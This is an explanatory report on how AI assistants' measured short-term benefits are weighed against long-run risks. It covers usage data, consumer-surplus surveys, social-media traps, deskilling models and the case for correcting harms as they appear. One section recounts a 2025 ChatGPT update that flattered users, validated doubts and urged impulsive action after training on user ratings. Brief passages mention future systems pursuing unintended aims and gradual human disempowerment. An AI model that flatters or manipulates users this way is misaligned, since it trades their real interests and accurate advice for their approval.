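# Short-term benefits of AI assistants against long-run risks: how the tradeoff is argued and measured

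## What is being weighed: assistants, benefits and three kinds of long-run risk

An AI assistant is a general-purpose conversational system, such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini or Doubao. People type or speak a request, and the system replies in ordinary language. They use it for many everyday tasks, like understanding a tax form, rewriting a letter or checking a calculation. AI companions run on similar technology, but people use them mainly as a friend, partner or confidant. The two categories overlap, since many people also talk to general assistants about their troubles.

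A short-term benefit is a gain that researchers can measure during use or within a few weeks of it, such as an hour saved or a better essay. A long-run risk is a possible harm that appears only after months or years of use, across many users, or with later systems. People who study assistants disagree about whether the benefits justify the risks. They also disagree about the more basic question of how much they can learn about these hard-to-measure risks from benefits that are fairly easy to measure.

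### Who uses assistants, and for what

OpenAI's ChatGPT is probably the most widely used assistant. *ChatGPT Passes 100 Million Paying Subscribers as OpenAI Rolls Out Dots Worldwide* (Faisal, 2026) reports company figures of about 1.2 billion weekly users at the start of December 2026, up from a little over 900 million in February, and more than 100 million paying subscribers. DataReportal's *Digital 2026* estimated that all standalone AI services had roughly 1.5 billion monthly users in October 2025. These totals can overstate the number of people because one person may have two accounts.

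The most detailed account of what people do with ChatGPT is *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), by a team based mostly at OpenAI. The team sampled about 1.1 million conversations from the free and paid consumer plans between May 2024 and June 2025, took one message from each, and had a language model sort the messages by topic so that no researcher read them. Practical guidance, which includes how-to advice, tutoring and brainstorming, made up 28.8% of use, seeking information 24.4% and writing 23.9% (exact shares as quoted in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026). Relationships and personal reflection accounted for 1.9% of messages. Use outside work grew faster than use for work, rising from 53% of messages in June 2024 to 73% a year later.

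The 1.9% is a share of messages and does not measure how many people use ChatGPT this way. Among the 625 regular American ChatGPT users whom Zhao and colleagues recruited, about four in five had used AI for social purposes at some time, although relationships and personal reflection made up only 3.2% of the conversations the researchers collected. ChatGPT users were sending about 2.6 billion messages a day by June 2025, and 1.9% of that is about 50 million. The sample behind the 1.9% excludes minors, business accounts and all companion apps, and it ends when ChatGPT had little more than half its present audience. A rival ranking by Marc Zao-Sanders put therapy and companionship first among all uses of generative AI, but Chatterji and colleagues think it is unrepresentative because he compiled it by hand from online posts and articles.

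Use at work is common but mostly light. In August 2026, 16% of US employees used AI daily in their role, 32% at least a few times a week and 53% at least a few times a year, according to Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The share using it at least a few times a year was 21% in 2023 and 40% in 2025, according to Gallup's *AI Use at Work Has Nearly Doubled in Two Years*. *Organizational AI Adoption Jumps Six Points* (Kemp, 2026) reports that in the second quarter of 2026, employees who use AI most often used it for writing and editing (51%), search or research (49%) and general problem-solving (39%), while only 16% used it for coding. *Nearly half of employed US adults say they use Generative AI* (Nordqvist, 2026) reports from a separate national survey that 45.2% of employed adults used generative AI for their jobs in May 2026, but that it accounted for just 6.3% of all work hours.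 The same survey puts the time saved at 2.2% of work hours, or about 53 minutes in a forty-hour week.

### Three kinds of long-run risk

Some of the risks fall on the user over months and years. *Long-term Measurements* (Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes effects that appear or grow stronger only as a person keeps using a system. A user might become lonelier or more emotionally dependent, or lose skills because the assistant now does the task, which researchers call deskilling. Beliefs and goals might shift gradually across many conversations, and for some people existing mental health problems might get worse. In the paper's example, a single mention of low mood means something different when it is part of a worsening trend, and a safety test that examines one conversation at a time will miss the trend. The paper argues for better measurement. The controlled studies of repeated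 use that it describes ran for between three and twelve weeks, so claims about years of use involve a good deal of extrapolation.

Other risks fall on society over years and decades. One is to shared knowledge, since people who get private answers from an assistant may write fewer public ones, and if millions consult the same few systems, their ideas may grow more alike. Another, called gradual disempowerment, is the loss of human influence. Companies, governments and voters could each hand over tasks and decisions to AI for sensible reasons, until people no longer control the institutions they depend on. This is hard to detect in studies of individual users because it could happen without making any user worse off at any step.

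The gravest risk is existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects. Nearly everyone who worries about it expects it to come from later, far more capable systems, which might pursue aims their developers did not intend or give a small group the means to do enormous damage. Today's assistants are relevant largely because the income from them helps developers build the next ones. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* lists advertising, subscriptions, business services and usage fees as the company's sources of income.

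### Four ways a short-term gain can mislead

Even if a careful study confirms that an assistant helps people, that finding could still be misleading about the longer run in several ways.

**The early measure stops tracking what matters.** A news site that ranks headlines by clicks initially learns something about what its readers want. Over time, its writers learn to write headlines that attract clicks but disappoint people who open the article, so clicks rise while readers get less out of the site. Mitchell and colleagues cite click-bait as a precedent for the risks they see in chatbots. Similarly, a developer that trains an assistant on users' ratings could end up with sycophancy, a tendency to agree with or flatter the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice.

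In statistics, a surrogate outcome is an early measure that stands in for a later outcome not yet observed. Doctors use blood pressure as a surrogate for strokes because waiting to count strokes takes years. A surrogate is safe to rely on when the treatment affects the later outcome only through the early measure. If the treatment can also act by another route, the two may diverge. Homework marks were a tolerable surrogate for learning as long as pupils did their own homework. An assistant can raise the marks without any learning taking place, so the old link between marks and learning no longer holds, however well established it was.

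**The same person is harmed later.** The short-term measure may be accurate. A driver who follows satellite navigation arrives sooner, but may find it hard, some years later, to cross town without it. Mitchell and colleagues point to research that links navigation systems to a decline in spatial skills. Asking users how they feel is a weak way to detect such a decline. Kemp (2026) reports in *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* that most people who frequently use AI at work notice no change in mental effort, but people who still have the assistant may not know what they could do without it. Researchers can check this directly with a removal test, which measures how people perform after the assistant is taken away.

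**The harm falls on other people.** A commuter who drives instead of taking the bus saves twenty minutes but adds exhaust and traffic for everyone along the route. Economists call a harm or benefit to people other than the one who chooses an externality. The commuter's satisfaction with the car doesn't measure the air quality. Similarly, what users would pay for assistants doesn't include any effects of their use on everyone else. By one estimate that Chatterji and colleagues cite, American users gained at least $97 billion in value from generative AI in 2024, and that figure leaves out those effects. Externalities can also be good, as when a patient who has understood a diagnosis explains it to the rest of the family.

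**The danger comes from a different, later system.** Suppose a town's residents buy sparklers from a local firm with a spotless safety record, and their purchases help the firm build an explosives factory beside the school. The sparklers are safe and the customers are right to enjoy them, but no study of sparklers would measure the danger of the factory. Similarly, a trial of a present-day assistant might reveal something about the developer's competence and care, but it does not test the later system that could cause a catastrophe.

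These problems do not correspond one-to-one with the three kinds of risk. A poor surrogate measure can miss harm to a whole profession as easily as harm to one student, and a user who loses a skill may harm colleagues too. The problems do, however, need different remedies. Following the same users for longer would help detect delayed harm to those users, but it would help much less with harm to bystanders and would reveal almost nothing about how dangerous a future system might be.

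### Telling cause from coincidence

To say that an assistant helped someone is to compare what happened with what would have happened without it (the counterfactual). If Y(1) is a person's outcome with the assistant and Y(0) is the same person's outcome without it, the assistant's effect is Y(1) − Y(0). Nobody can observe both outcomes for one person at the same time.

An assistant's benefit depends heavily on the alternative it is compared with, and the same answer can be a large gain over one alternative and a loss against another. Chatterji and colleagues describe information-seeking on ChatGPT as a very close substitute for web search, so for many questions the fair comparison is with a search engine. For others it is with a colleague, a professional the user could not have afforded, or no help at all.

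Comparing users with non-users does not solve the problem, because the two groups differed to begin with. Jones (2026), in *AI Benefits at Work Unevenly Distributed*, found that employees who use AI are more likely to hold good-quality jobs already, so their satisfaction might come from the job rather than from AI. Kemp found that 45% of employees who use AI for one or two purposes say it has improved their productivity, against 90% of those who use it for seven or more. Wider use may bring larger gains, but Kemp warns that people who already find AI valuable may look for further uses, or that some jobs may offer more openings for it.

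A randomised trial gets around this by letting chance decide who receives the assistant. With enough participants, the groups will be alike on average, even in traits nobody measured, so a later difference between them is good evidence of an effect. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) shows why the comparison group matters. In this trial, 992 people discussed relationships with a language model for 15 to 20 minutes on each of five days. Some talked to a model that remembered earlier sessions, some to a model that drew on a questionnaire they had filled in, and the rest to a model with no personal information. Over the five days, participants' views of the model's competence, usefulness and closeness to them changed, mainly because of repeated exposure, which all three groups shared, rather than personalisation. Since every participant talked to a model, the trial cannot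 measure the effect of using an assistant, only the effect of personalising one.

Trials also have weaknesses. Participants drop out, know that researchers are watching, and often use the system on a schedule they would not have chosen. As Zhao and colleagues point out, a trial that introduces people to an assistant measures its effect on beginners. The effect on people who have used one for years may be different.

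Studies measure outcomes on different scales, so researchers often convert results into standard deviations (SD), the typical spread of scores in the group studied. The effect size is the difference between the two groups' averages divided by that spread. If test scores typically vary by 10 points and the assistant raises the average by 2, the effect is 0.2 SD, enough to move a student from the 50th percentile of a bell-shaped distribution to about the 58th. An effect of 0.5 SD would move the same student to about the 69th. Among ChatGPT users whom Zhao and colleagues assigned to two weeks without assistants, loneliness fell by 0.10 SD relative to a comparison group, roughly a move from the 50th percentile to the 46th.

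Small effects require large trials to detect. Akbulut and colleagues calculated that they would need about 380 people in each group for a 90% chance of detecting an effect of 0.30 SD. The required number grows with the inverse square of the effect, so a similar trial would need about nine times as many people to detect an effect of 0.10 SD. Researchers call a result statistically significant when a difference at least that large would arise by chance less than 5% of the time if there were no real effect. A non-significant result does not establish that the effect is zero, because the trial may have been too small to detect it. This matters particularly for long-run harms, since an effect too small to detect in a few hundred people over a month could still be important across a billion people over ten years.

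### Where the positions divide

Four positions recur in the debate. Some people argue that present benefits deserve the most weight because they are large and observable, while many of the feared harms remain conjecture. Others argue that repeated use can undo these benefits by eroding the skills, relationships and shared knowledge that made the help worth having. People mainly concerned about catastrophe argue that the usefulness of today's assistants is very little evidence about the safety of later systems. Still others agree that the danger is real but would accept some risk of catastrophe for what advanced AI might bring, such as cures for diseases that are killing people now.

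Part of this disagreement is factual. Evidence could in principle change minds about whether people keep their skills, whether comfort from an assistant lasts, and whether slower development would make later systems safer. Another part concerns whose interests count, and how much. Two people might agree that a system has a 1% chance of causing human extinction and a good chance of ending most cancers. The risk may seem worth taking to someone who counts only people alive today, especially if that person is already ill. For someone who gives equal weight to everyone who could live in the centuries ahead, the same 1% may outweigh every cure, and further trials of assistants would not narrow their disagreement.

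## The case for giving present benefits the most weight

People who put present benefits first begin by arguing that these benefits are easier to verify. If an assistant helps someone understand a diagnosis, researchers can soon ask that person about it or test their understanding. The evidence for long-run harms is much weaker, since the controlled studies that Mitchell and colleagues describe lasted weeks rather than years.

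A second argument is that users should judge the tradeoff for themselves. Adults who keep returning to an assistant presumably have reasons, and they know things about their own lives that researchers don't, including what they would have done without it. Holders of this view can accept that people make mistakes, as long as they think an official choosing for everyone would make more.

Proponents also point to people with few alternatives. A wealthy tenant with a question about a lease can call a lawyer, while a poor one may have only a web search. An assistant's answer therefore helps the poorer tenant more, and restricting assistants would hurt that tenant more. Finally, they argue that societies can usually notice and correct the harms of a new technology as they appear, so acting on today's benefits is not reckless.

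### Putting a price on a month without AI

Economists have tried to measure the benefit of AI assistants by estimating users' willingness to accept, the smallest payment for which they would give up the tools for a stated time. In *What is Generative AI Worth?*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) asked American users whether they would give up all AI tools like ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude or Copilot for one month, starting the next morning, in exchange for money. Each person answered yes or no to one offer, picked at random from $1, $10, $20, $50, $100, $200 and $500. After discarding poor responses, the team had 1,491 answers from July 2025 and 1,908 from March 2026. Participants came from Prolific, an online survey panel, with quotas to match the US population by age, gender and ethnicity.

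One yes or no reveals only whether a person's price lies above or below the offer. But since chance decided who saw which offer, the researchers could compare the share of refusals at each amount and fit a curve through them:

P(accept an offer of *p* dollars) = Λ(α + β ln *p*)

Here Λ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1, and the researchers estimated α and β from the data. The median willingness to accept is the offer that half of users would accept, which equals exp(−α/β). The researchers calculated the mean as the area under the demand curve from $0 to $500, where the curve shows the share of users who would refuse each amount.

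They treat the mean as the average user's consumer surplus, the value a person gets from a good beyond what they pay for it. This also works for subscribers. Someone who gives up a $20-a-month service saves the $20, so any compensation they still demand reflects value above the price.

| | July 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean willingness to accept, per month | $98.00 | $124.50 |
| Median willingness to accept, per month | about $3.40 | about $11.40 |
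| US adult users | 98.8 million | 115.3 million |
| Consumer surplus, per year | $116 billion | $172 billion |

The 2025 median is less certain than it appears in the table, since the paper also gives it as $2.27. The user numbers come from a separate survey, which found that 48% and later 56% of American adults used generative AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied those shares to the roughly 206 million Americans aged 18 to 64. Multiplying 115 million users by $124.50 a month over 12 months gives about $172 billion a year.

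The same group ran another wave in July 2026. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* puts the surplus at $183 billion, 58% more than a year earlier. Between July 2025 and March 2026, most of the growth came from a higher value per user. After March, the value per user fell slightly and growth came from new users. Since the mean value per user was no higher than in March, a total of $183 billion implies at least 122 million users.

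Defenders of present benefits often compare these totals with what the companies earn, and on the estimates they cite, users keep most of the value. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite an estimate that generative AI earned $14.2 billion in consumer revenue worldwide in 2025, less than a tenth of their figure for American users' surplus in March 2026. In a newspaper article quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI*, Collis and Brynjolfsson compare the earlier estimate of $97 billion for 2024 with roughly $7 billion in US revenue.

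### A few users hold most of the value

Using the median instead of the mean reduces the total to about $16 billion (115 million users × $11.40 a month × 12 months), less than a tenth of the headline figure.

Both numbers can be right if a few users value AI far more than the rest. Suppose ten users would need $1, $2, $4, $7, $10, $13, $58, $200, $450 and $500 to go a month without AI. Their mean is $124.50 and their median is $11.50, close to the real results. The three users who value AI most account for 92% of the total value, while half the group would give it up for the month for $10 or less. Stanford Digital Economy Lab similarly concludes from the actual gap between mean and median that a small number of users get outsized value.

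In the March 2026 wave, regular users' median valuation of AI was about $37 a month higher than that of infrequent users, after the researchers accounted for other traits. Using AI for work added about $9.

The survey shows little sign that people with the fewest alternatives gain most. People with higher incomes valued AI more and those outside urban areas valued it less, but both differences became statistically insignificant once the researchers accounted for how much people used it. A college degree made no clear difference with or without that adjustment. A defender of the claim could fairly reply that dollars are a poor way to compare rich and poor, since someone short of money may accept $20 to give up a tool that helps them a great deal. The survey also did not ask whether respondents had a doctor or lawyer to turn to, so studies of access to information are a better test of the claim.

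Economists still use the mean because multiplying it by the number of users gives the total compensation that all of them would need. Multiplying the median does not give that total. If a government were considering a ban on AI tools, the total would show whether the ban's benefits were large enough, in principle, to compensate everyone who lost access. The three keenest users in the example would lose $1,150 a month between them, and that loss is real even if the other seven barely notice. The median shows how much a typical user would miss AI. Because the mean counts each dollar equally, whoever receives it, people who care about inequality have good reason to look at both.

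The mean also has a practical weakness, because it depends heavily on a few answers. With seven offers, about 270 people in the March survey would have seen the $500 one, and the 12% who refused it would be only about 33 people. Those 33 might have needed far more, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues count no value above $500 for anyone, and they suggest that their total may be too low for this reason.

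### Whether the figure measures welfare

Nobody in the survey had to give anything up, and people answering hypothetical questions often misjudge what they would do for real money. Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge this but reply that the same bias probably affected both waves of the survey, so the growth in value between them is more informative than the value measured in either one.

A harder problem is that some of the $124.50 could reflect the discomfort of breaking a habit. A smoker might demand a large sum to go a month without cigarettes and still wish never to have started. Frequent users report the highest values, but one would expect that whether AI was useful to them or merely hard to put down. The researchers list "digital addiction" among the effects that their estimate leaves out. A defender could add that half of users would give up all AI for a month for about $11 or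 less, which hardly suggests a widespread compulsion. That argument works for the typical user, but less well for the small group whose answers produce most of the total. A better test would be to pay people in that group to stop using AI, then ask them again a month later how much they would want to go without it. If their price had fallen sharply, habit probably accounted for a large part of the original figure.

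Users may also be unaware of later costs, such as a fading skill, and so leave them out of the price they give. That price also excludes externalities, the effects on other people. Brynjolfsson and colleagues accept both limits and say that theirs is "not a full welfare analysis". They reply that some omitted effects would raise the estimate and others would lower it. People may gain expertise from assistants as well as lose it, scientific discovery may speed up or slow down, and the gains to the companies that make the tools are not counted. This is a reasonable defence against anyone who assumes that the true figure must be lower, but it does not show that the omitted effects cancel out, and some of them could be larger than the surplus itself.

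The most damaging objection comes from research on social media. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2023), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, asked American college students how much they would need to be paid to deactivate their accounts for four weeks while everyone else kept theirs. TikTok users wanted $59 on average and Instagram users $47. By the usual measure, both platforms create a large surplus. The researchers then asked about deactivating the accounts of all participating students at the respondent's university, which they promised to do if enough students signed up. The average TikTok user would *pay* $28 for this to happen, and the average Instagram user $10.

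The two answers are consistent because they compare the product with different alternatives. Let *u*(1, *X*) be a person's wellbeing, in dollars, from using a free product that a share *X* of other people use, and *u*(0, *X*) the wellbeing from staying off it while they use it. Set wellbeing in a world where nobody uses it, *u*(0, 0), to zero. Then:

- value of using it, given that others do = *u*(1, *X*) − *u*(0, *X*)
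- value of the product's existence = *u*(1, *X*) − *u*(0, 0) = *u*(1, *X*)

For TikTok, the first value was $59 and the second was −$28, which implies that being left out while others stayed on was worth about −$87. Students used TikTok because being left out was worse, even though many would have preferred a world without it. Bursztyn and colleagues call this a product market trap. It can arise whenever a product's spread makes life worse for people who don't use it, even if users are neither addicted nor ignorant. The willingness-to-accept survey of AI users would not reveal such a trap, because Brynjolfsson and colleagues asked each person about giving up AI on their own.

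The samples were small, with 291 TikTok and 230 Instagram users, and included only students willing to join a deactivation study. But the strongest reply comes from the same experiment. When the researchers asked users of navigation and maps apps the same questions, the apps' value stayed large and positive even if everyone were to give them up. So the trap is specific to certain products. Many uses of an assistant are more like using a map than using TikTok, because one person's better recipe or working spreadsheet doesn't affect a neighbour who goes without.

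Where people compete, an assistant may be more like TikTok. In *Social Dynamics of AI Adoption*, Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues (2025) offered parents of teenagers a chance to obtain a three-month premium AI subscription for their child. Parents were willing to pay over 60% more if 80% of other teenagers in their state used AI than if 20% did. The researchers also told half of the 993 parents in their main experiment about a trial in which high-school students with unrestricted AI later scored nearly 20% lower when tested without it. These parents went from expecting AI to improve quantitative skills to expecting it to harm those skills, yet the amount they would pay hardly changed. However, 57% of them would have preferred that no student use AI, compared with 44% of parents who had not read about the trial.

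Parents who learned of a possible downside still wanted the subscription, which weakens the objection from ignorance. But many of the same parents wanted a world in which nobody's child had one, which strengthens the objection from the trap. Follow-up experiments found little sign that heavy use by other teenagers had simply convinced parents that AI works, as a defender might suggest. Telling parents that more teenagers used AI did not significantly raise their opinion of its quality.

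The defender's better reply is that schoolwork is a special case, because parents were choosing for their children and marks depend partly on rank. Schools can also act for everyone at once, and Bursztyn and colleagues suggest that they adopt structured tutoring tools or agree on common limits. Those measures wouldn't affect an adult who uses AI to fill in a tax form. No one knows how much of the $172 billion comes from uses like that and how much comes from keeping up with other people. Economists could find out by asking AI users the second question the students answered, which was about everyone giving it up together.

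### Correcting harms as they appear

If the measured surplus leaves out some long-run harms, the case for present benefits depends more on whether societies can repair damage later. *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes the fullest argument that they can. Narayanan and Kapoor use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which transformed societies over decades and under human control.

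"AI as Normal Technology" separates inventing new AI methods from building useful products and from the slower process of people and organisations changing how they work. A breakthrough can be sudden, but the later stages can only go so fast. Factories took nearly forty years after Edison's first central power station to get much productivity from electricity, because owners first had to redesign their buildings and the way people worked in them. Hospitals and other high-stakes users change even more slowly because their failures can do serious harm. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it assisted with at most 3.5% of work hours, and the share was still only 6.3% in May 2026.

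Slow change gives institutions time to respond to harms. After the "flash crash" of 2010, in which automated trading probably played a part, regulators brought in circuit breakers that pause trading. Cruise, a self-driving car company, deployed its vehicles aggressively, had worse safety results than its rival Waymo and lost its licence. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore favour resilience, which means preparing society to limit and recover from damage, over restricting a technology before anyone knows what harms it will cause. They also argue that a state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject.

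Kapoor and Narayanan took the argument further in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026). They argue that restrictions based on anticipated harms need a stronger justification than those based on demonstrated ones, partly because limiting what companies release also takes useful tools away from the public. Their main precedent is computer security, where internet worms once did billions of dollars in damage. The lasting response was better software, automated testing and rewards for finding flaws, with no restriction on who could go online.

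The two authors only partly agree with defenders of present benefits. They call catastrophe from AI systems with the wrong aims a speculative risk, but they regard inequality, job losses and the erosion of social trust as serious dangers with ample historical precedent. Their view supports the claim that people can correct harms, but not the claim that long-run harms in general are conjecture.

It also fits some harms better than others. A crash involving a driverless car has a time, a place and an obvious company to blame. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that with social media, researchers still dispute which harms the platforms caused, market pressure did not make the platforms safer, and regulators were slow to act. Several of the feared effects of assistants, such as a gradual loss of skill or a slow rise in loneliness, resemble the harms of social media much more than a car crash. Limits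 on the speed of adoption are also weaker for assistants. A hospital must test a diagnostic tool before adopting it, but nobody has to approve a person's decision to ask ChatGPT about a rash or a failing marriage. For private use on ChatGPT's scale, correcting harms in time would therefore depend on researchers looking for them early.

Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that governments' record on resilience is not encouraging. In 2026 they described the US response as underwhelming, even on measures such as transparency and auditing that people on both sides of the debate support. That November, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) called resilience "the most neglected component" of society's defences and announced a research organisation to study how institutions should adapt. They still expect the speed of AI's effects to depend on how quickly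 people and organisations change.

Narayanan (2026) attached a condition to that expectation in *What will be left for us to work on?*, telling a machine-learning conference in July that the framework holds "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, such as AI systems that repeatedly improve themselves. If one came, the decades that factories had for adjusting to electricity would be a poor guide to how long people would have to correct a mistake.

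## The case that repeated use can undo its own benefits

People who take this view usually accept that assistants help, but worry that repeated use may weaken things the help depends on, such as a user's own judgement or patience with other people. Someone who skips a day's exercise to finish a report has probably made a sensible choice, but making the same choice every day for a year could harm their health. Adding up each day's benefit would miss this harm, because it comes from the repetition.

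### Training on the rating of the moment

One version of the argument begins with how developers train assistants. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate answers or choose the better of two, and training makes the system more likely to produce the kind they preferred. People give these ratings shortly after reading an answer, so the ratings cannot reflect what happens to the raters over the following year.

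In *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI*, Denton, Davani and colleagues (2026) describe alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend, as myopic when developers attend to what users prefer now and neglect what repeated use does to them. Users tend to give an answer a good rating immediately if it saves them effort or reassures them. If hundreds of such answers left a user less capable or more isolated, no rating would reflect it, and training would continue to favour them.

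Developers use signals other than user approval. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists whether answers are correct, helpful, safe and consistent with the company's published rules, as well as whether users like them. Some developers also train models to follow written principles. These methods make training less likely to reward a pleasant falsehood, but developers still mostly use them to judge one answer at a time.

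The clearest case of ratings distorting a model's training is an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT. OpenAI released the update over 24 and 25 April 2025. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had noticed a problem. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

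The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including a new reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. In OpenAI's early assessment, the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. The thumbs data probably made this worse, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. In its first statement, the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

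Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. But its automated tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. No test in the release process measured sycophancy, so OpenAI had to weigh the testers' concerns against the users' approval, and it chose to release the model. It later called this the wrong decision and promised to block releases over behaviour problems even when the metrics looked good.

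The episode shows that users' approval can diverge from their interests, and that a developer may not notice until after release. The update was in use for only a few days, so the episode does not show that sycophancy harms people in the long run. It is also unclear how much of the change came from the thumbs data alone. A defender of present benefits could count the episode as a success for correcting harms as they appear, because OpenAI withdrew the update within a week. But the fault was obvious, and a version that was only a little too agreeable might have stayed in use for months. Experiments on sycophantic assistants suggest that this could matter.

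### Early gains and later costs in four parts of life

Denton and colleagues at Google review research on four facets of well-being and compare users' short-term gains with what they may lose in the long run.

The first is cognitive capacity. An assistant reduces mental effort, speeds up work and lets people attempt tasks they have never learned to do. They can also use it to talk through half-formed ideas for as long as they need. However, recall, critical thinking and professional judgement may weaken without practice, and a learner who gets good results with help may mistake them for understanding. According to the review, professionals need expertise to notice an assistant's mistakes, but heavy use may erode that expertise. The review also lists the risks to shared knowledge and to the variety of people's ideas.

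People use assistants to get advice about a quarrel, rehearse a difficult conversation or have company. Rehearsal can make the real conversation easier. But friends disagree, get tired and want something in return, and an assistant that does none of this gives its user no practice in dealing with it. Human relationships may then start to feel like hard work by comparison, and some people may withdraw from them.

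An AI assistant can quickly comfort an anxious or lonely person at any hour. Over months, someone who can always get reassurance may find it harder to tolerate uncertainty or to wait for a friend to call back. The expected effect differs between people. Denton and colleagues cite studies in which AI companions improved the longer-term well-being of users who already had moderate social networks, and others in which users became dependent and felt distress when separated from their companion.

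The last facet, identity and agency, covers people's sense of who they are and whether they direct their own lives. Users can explore an identity with an assistant without fear of being judged, and workers often feel more competent with its help. But someone who consults it about every choice may come to distrust their own intuition. People's descriptions of themselves can also shift towards their chatbot's personality, and in extreme cases an agreeable assistant can reinforce delusions. At work, people may stop feeling that what they produce is theirs, though this seems avoidable if they use AI as a collaborator and keep control of the main ideas.

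The evidence for these later harms is uneven. For example, the review cites a four-week trial of chatbot use as part of its evidence for long-term withdrawal and loneliness. Li, Jiang and Liu (2026) note in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* that the trial's updated report found no significant effects from the kinds of chatbot use that researchers assigned to participants. People who chose to use the chatbot more had worse outcomes, but they may have used it more because they were already struggling. Other harms on the list, such as the weakening of collective grief and solidarity when people take their troubles to private assistants, are closer to conjecture.

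Denton and colleagues see training methods as only part of the problem. They propose that developers train for users' long-term well-being, but acknowledge that someone would have to define it and that standards of well-being differ between people and cultures. People who think adults should judge the tradeoff for themselves may find this remedy as troubling as the problem.

### How a gain at work can turn into a loss

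An example with invented numbers shows how AI assistance can raise output at first and lower it later. Suppose a worker produces 100 units a year without AI. An assistant adds 15 units a year, but from the second year on, each year of use reduces what the worker could produce alone by 5 units.

| Year | Worker's own skill | Output with an unchanging assistant | Total gain so far | Output if the assistant improves by 5 a year |
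|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 115 | 15 | 115 |
| 2 | 95 | 110 | 25 | 115 |
| 3 | 90 | 105 | 30 | 115 |
| 4 | 85 | 100 | 30 | 115 |
| 5 | 80 | 95 | 25 | 115 |
| 6 | 75 | 90 | 15 | 115 |
| 7 | 70 | 85 | 0 | 115 |

If the assistant doesn't change, yearly output falls below the old level of 100 in the fifth year, and by the end of the seventh the losses have cancelled the earlier gains. A three-year study would show output 10% higher on average and above the old level in every year, though a careful reader might notice the downward trend.

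If the assistant improves by 5 units a year, it offsets the skill the worker loses. Output stays at 115 for as long as the assistant remains available, which hides the decline in skill. In a removal test after three years, the worker would produce 85 whether or not the assistant had improved. This decline matters only if the worker will ever need to work without the assistant or has some other use for the skill.

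The example doesn't explain why anyone would keep using a tool that leaves them worse off. Caosun and Aral (2026), in *The Augmentation Trap*, offer an explanation with a model in which someone chooses how much of a worker's job to hand to AI. If *S* is the worker's skill and *u* is the share of the work done with AI, then

output = (1 − *u*)*S* + (*α* + *βS* − *γu*)*u*

The first part is the worker's own contribution. In the second part, *α* is the help the tool gives regardless of expertise, *β* is how much that help grows with expertise, and *γ* makes each additional bit of use less productive. Skill moves gradually towards (1 − *u*) times the worker's full potential, so a worker who permanently hands over a quarter of the job ends up with three quarters of their potential skill.

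Even a worker who foresees all this may adopt the tool and eventually produce less than before, because the gains come before the losses and most people give more weight to the near future. In this model, the eventual shortfall in output is typically small, and the worker has already had the early gains. Caosun and Aral therefore reserve the term "augmentation trap" for a worse outcome, in which the worker has lower welfare over the whole career, judged by their own preferences, than if AI had never arrived. A worker who foresees the loss and decides alone cannot fall into this trap, because they could always choose not to use the tool.

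The trap arises only when someone other than the worker makes the decision. One of the two ways this can happen is that the decision-maker has a shorter horizon than the worker. In the toy example, a manager who leaves after three years sees a gain of 30 units, while a worker who stays for ten loses 75 units. In one of Caosun and Aral's illustrations, a manager who expects to stay three years hands 26% of the work to AI, whereas a worker planning a ten-year career would choose 14%. Under the manager's choice, the worker ends up with 75% of their potential skill instead of 86%.

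Alternatively, the firm may ignore what the skill is worth to the worker outside the job. A programmer in a city with many employers needs to code well to change jobs, and may also enjoy understanding how things work. If the firm counts only the programmer's output, a trap can arise even when the manager is as patient as the worker, provided the worker values the skill enough. In the toy example with an improving assistant, the programmer would find it harder to change jobs even though the firm would see no loss.

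Warning managers about skill loss would not be enough, because a manager in this model can foresee the loss perfectly and still prefer the early output. Caosun and Aral suggest tying managers' pay to their staff's later skills, or having junior lawyers draft an analysis before they see the AI's version. Under some conditions in the model, adoption leaves workers better off. The paper's examples are experienced doctors using diagnostic AI and routine data entry. The model assumes that AI use always reduces skill on balance, so it leaves out assistants that teach and new skills that people develop by working with them. The trap also requires someone other than the worker to decide on AI use, so it fits workplaces better than private use. A person who chooses to ask ChatGPT for help at home would lose out similarly only if they were short-sighted or misjudged the skill loss.

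Aouad, Lykouris and Zhong show in *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (2026) that output can fall even without a short-sighted manager. In their model, people build skill through effort, and they put in less effort when the assistant does more. A better assistant can then help workers at every skill level and still lower average output, because fewer workers become skilled. As an invented example, suppose novices produce 50, experts produce 100, and half the workforce is expert, for an average of 75. An assistant that adds 10 to everyone's output but leaves only a fifth of workers expert lowers the average to 70. A study that compared workers of equal skill with and without the assistant would still find a benefit.

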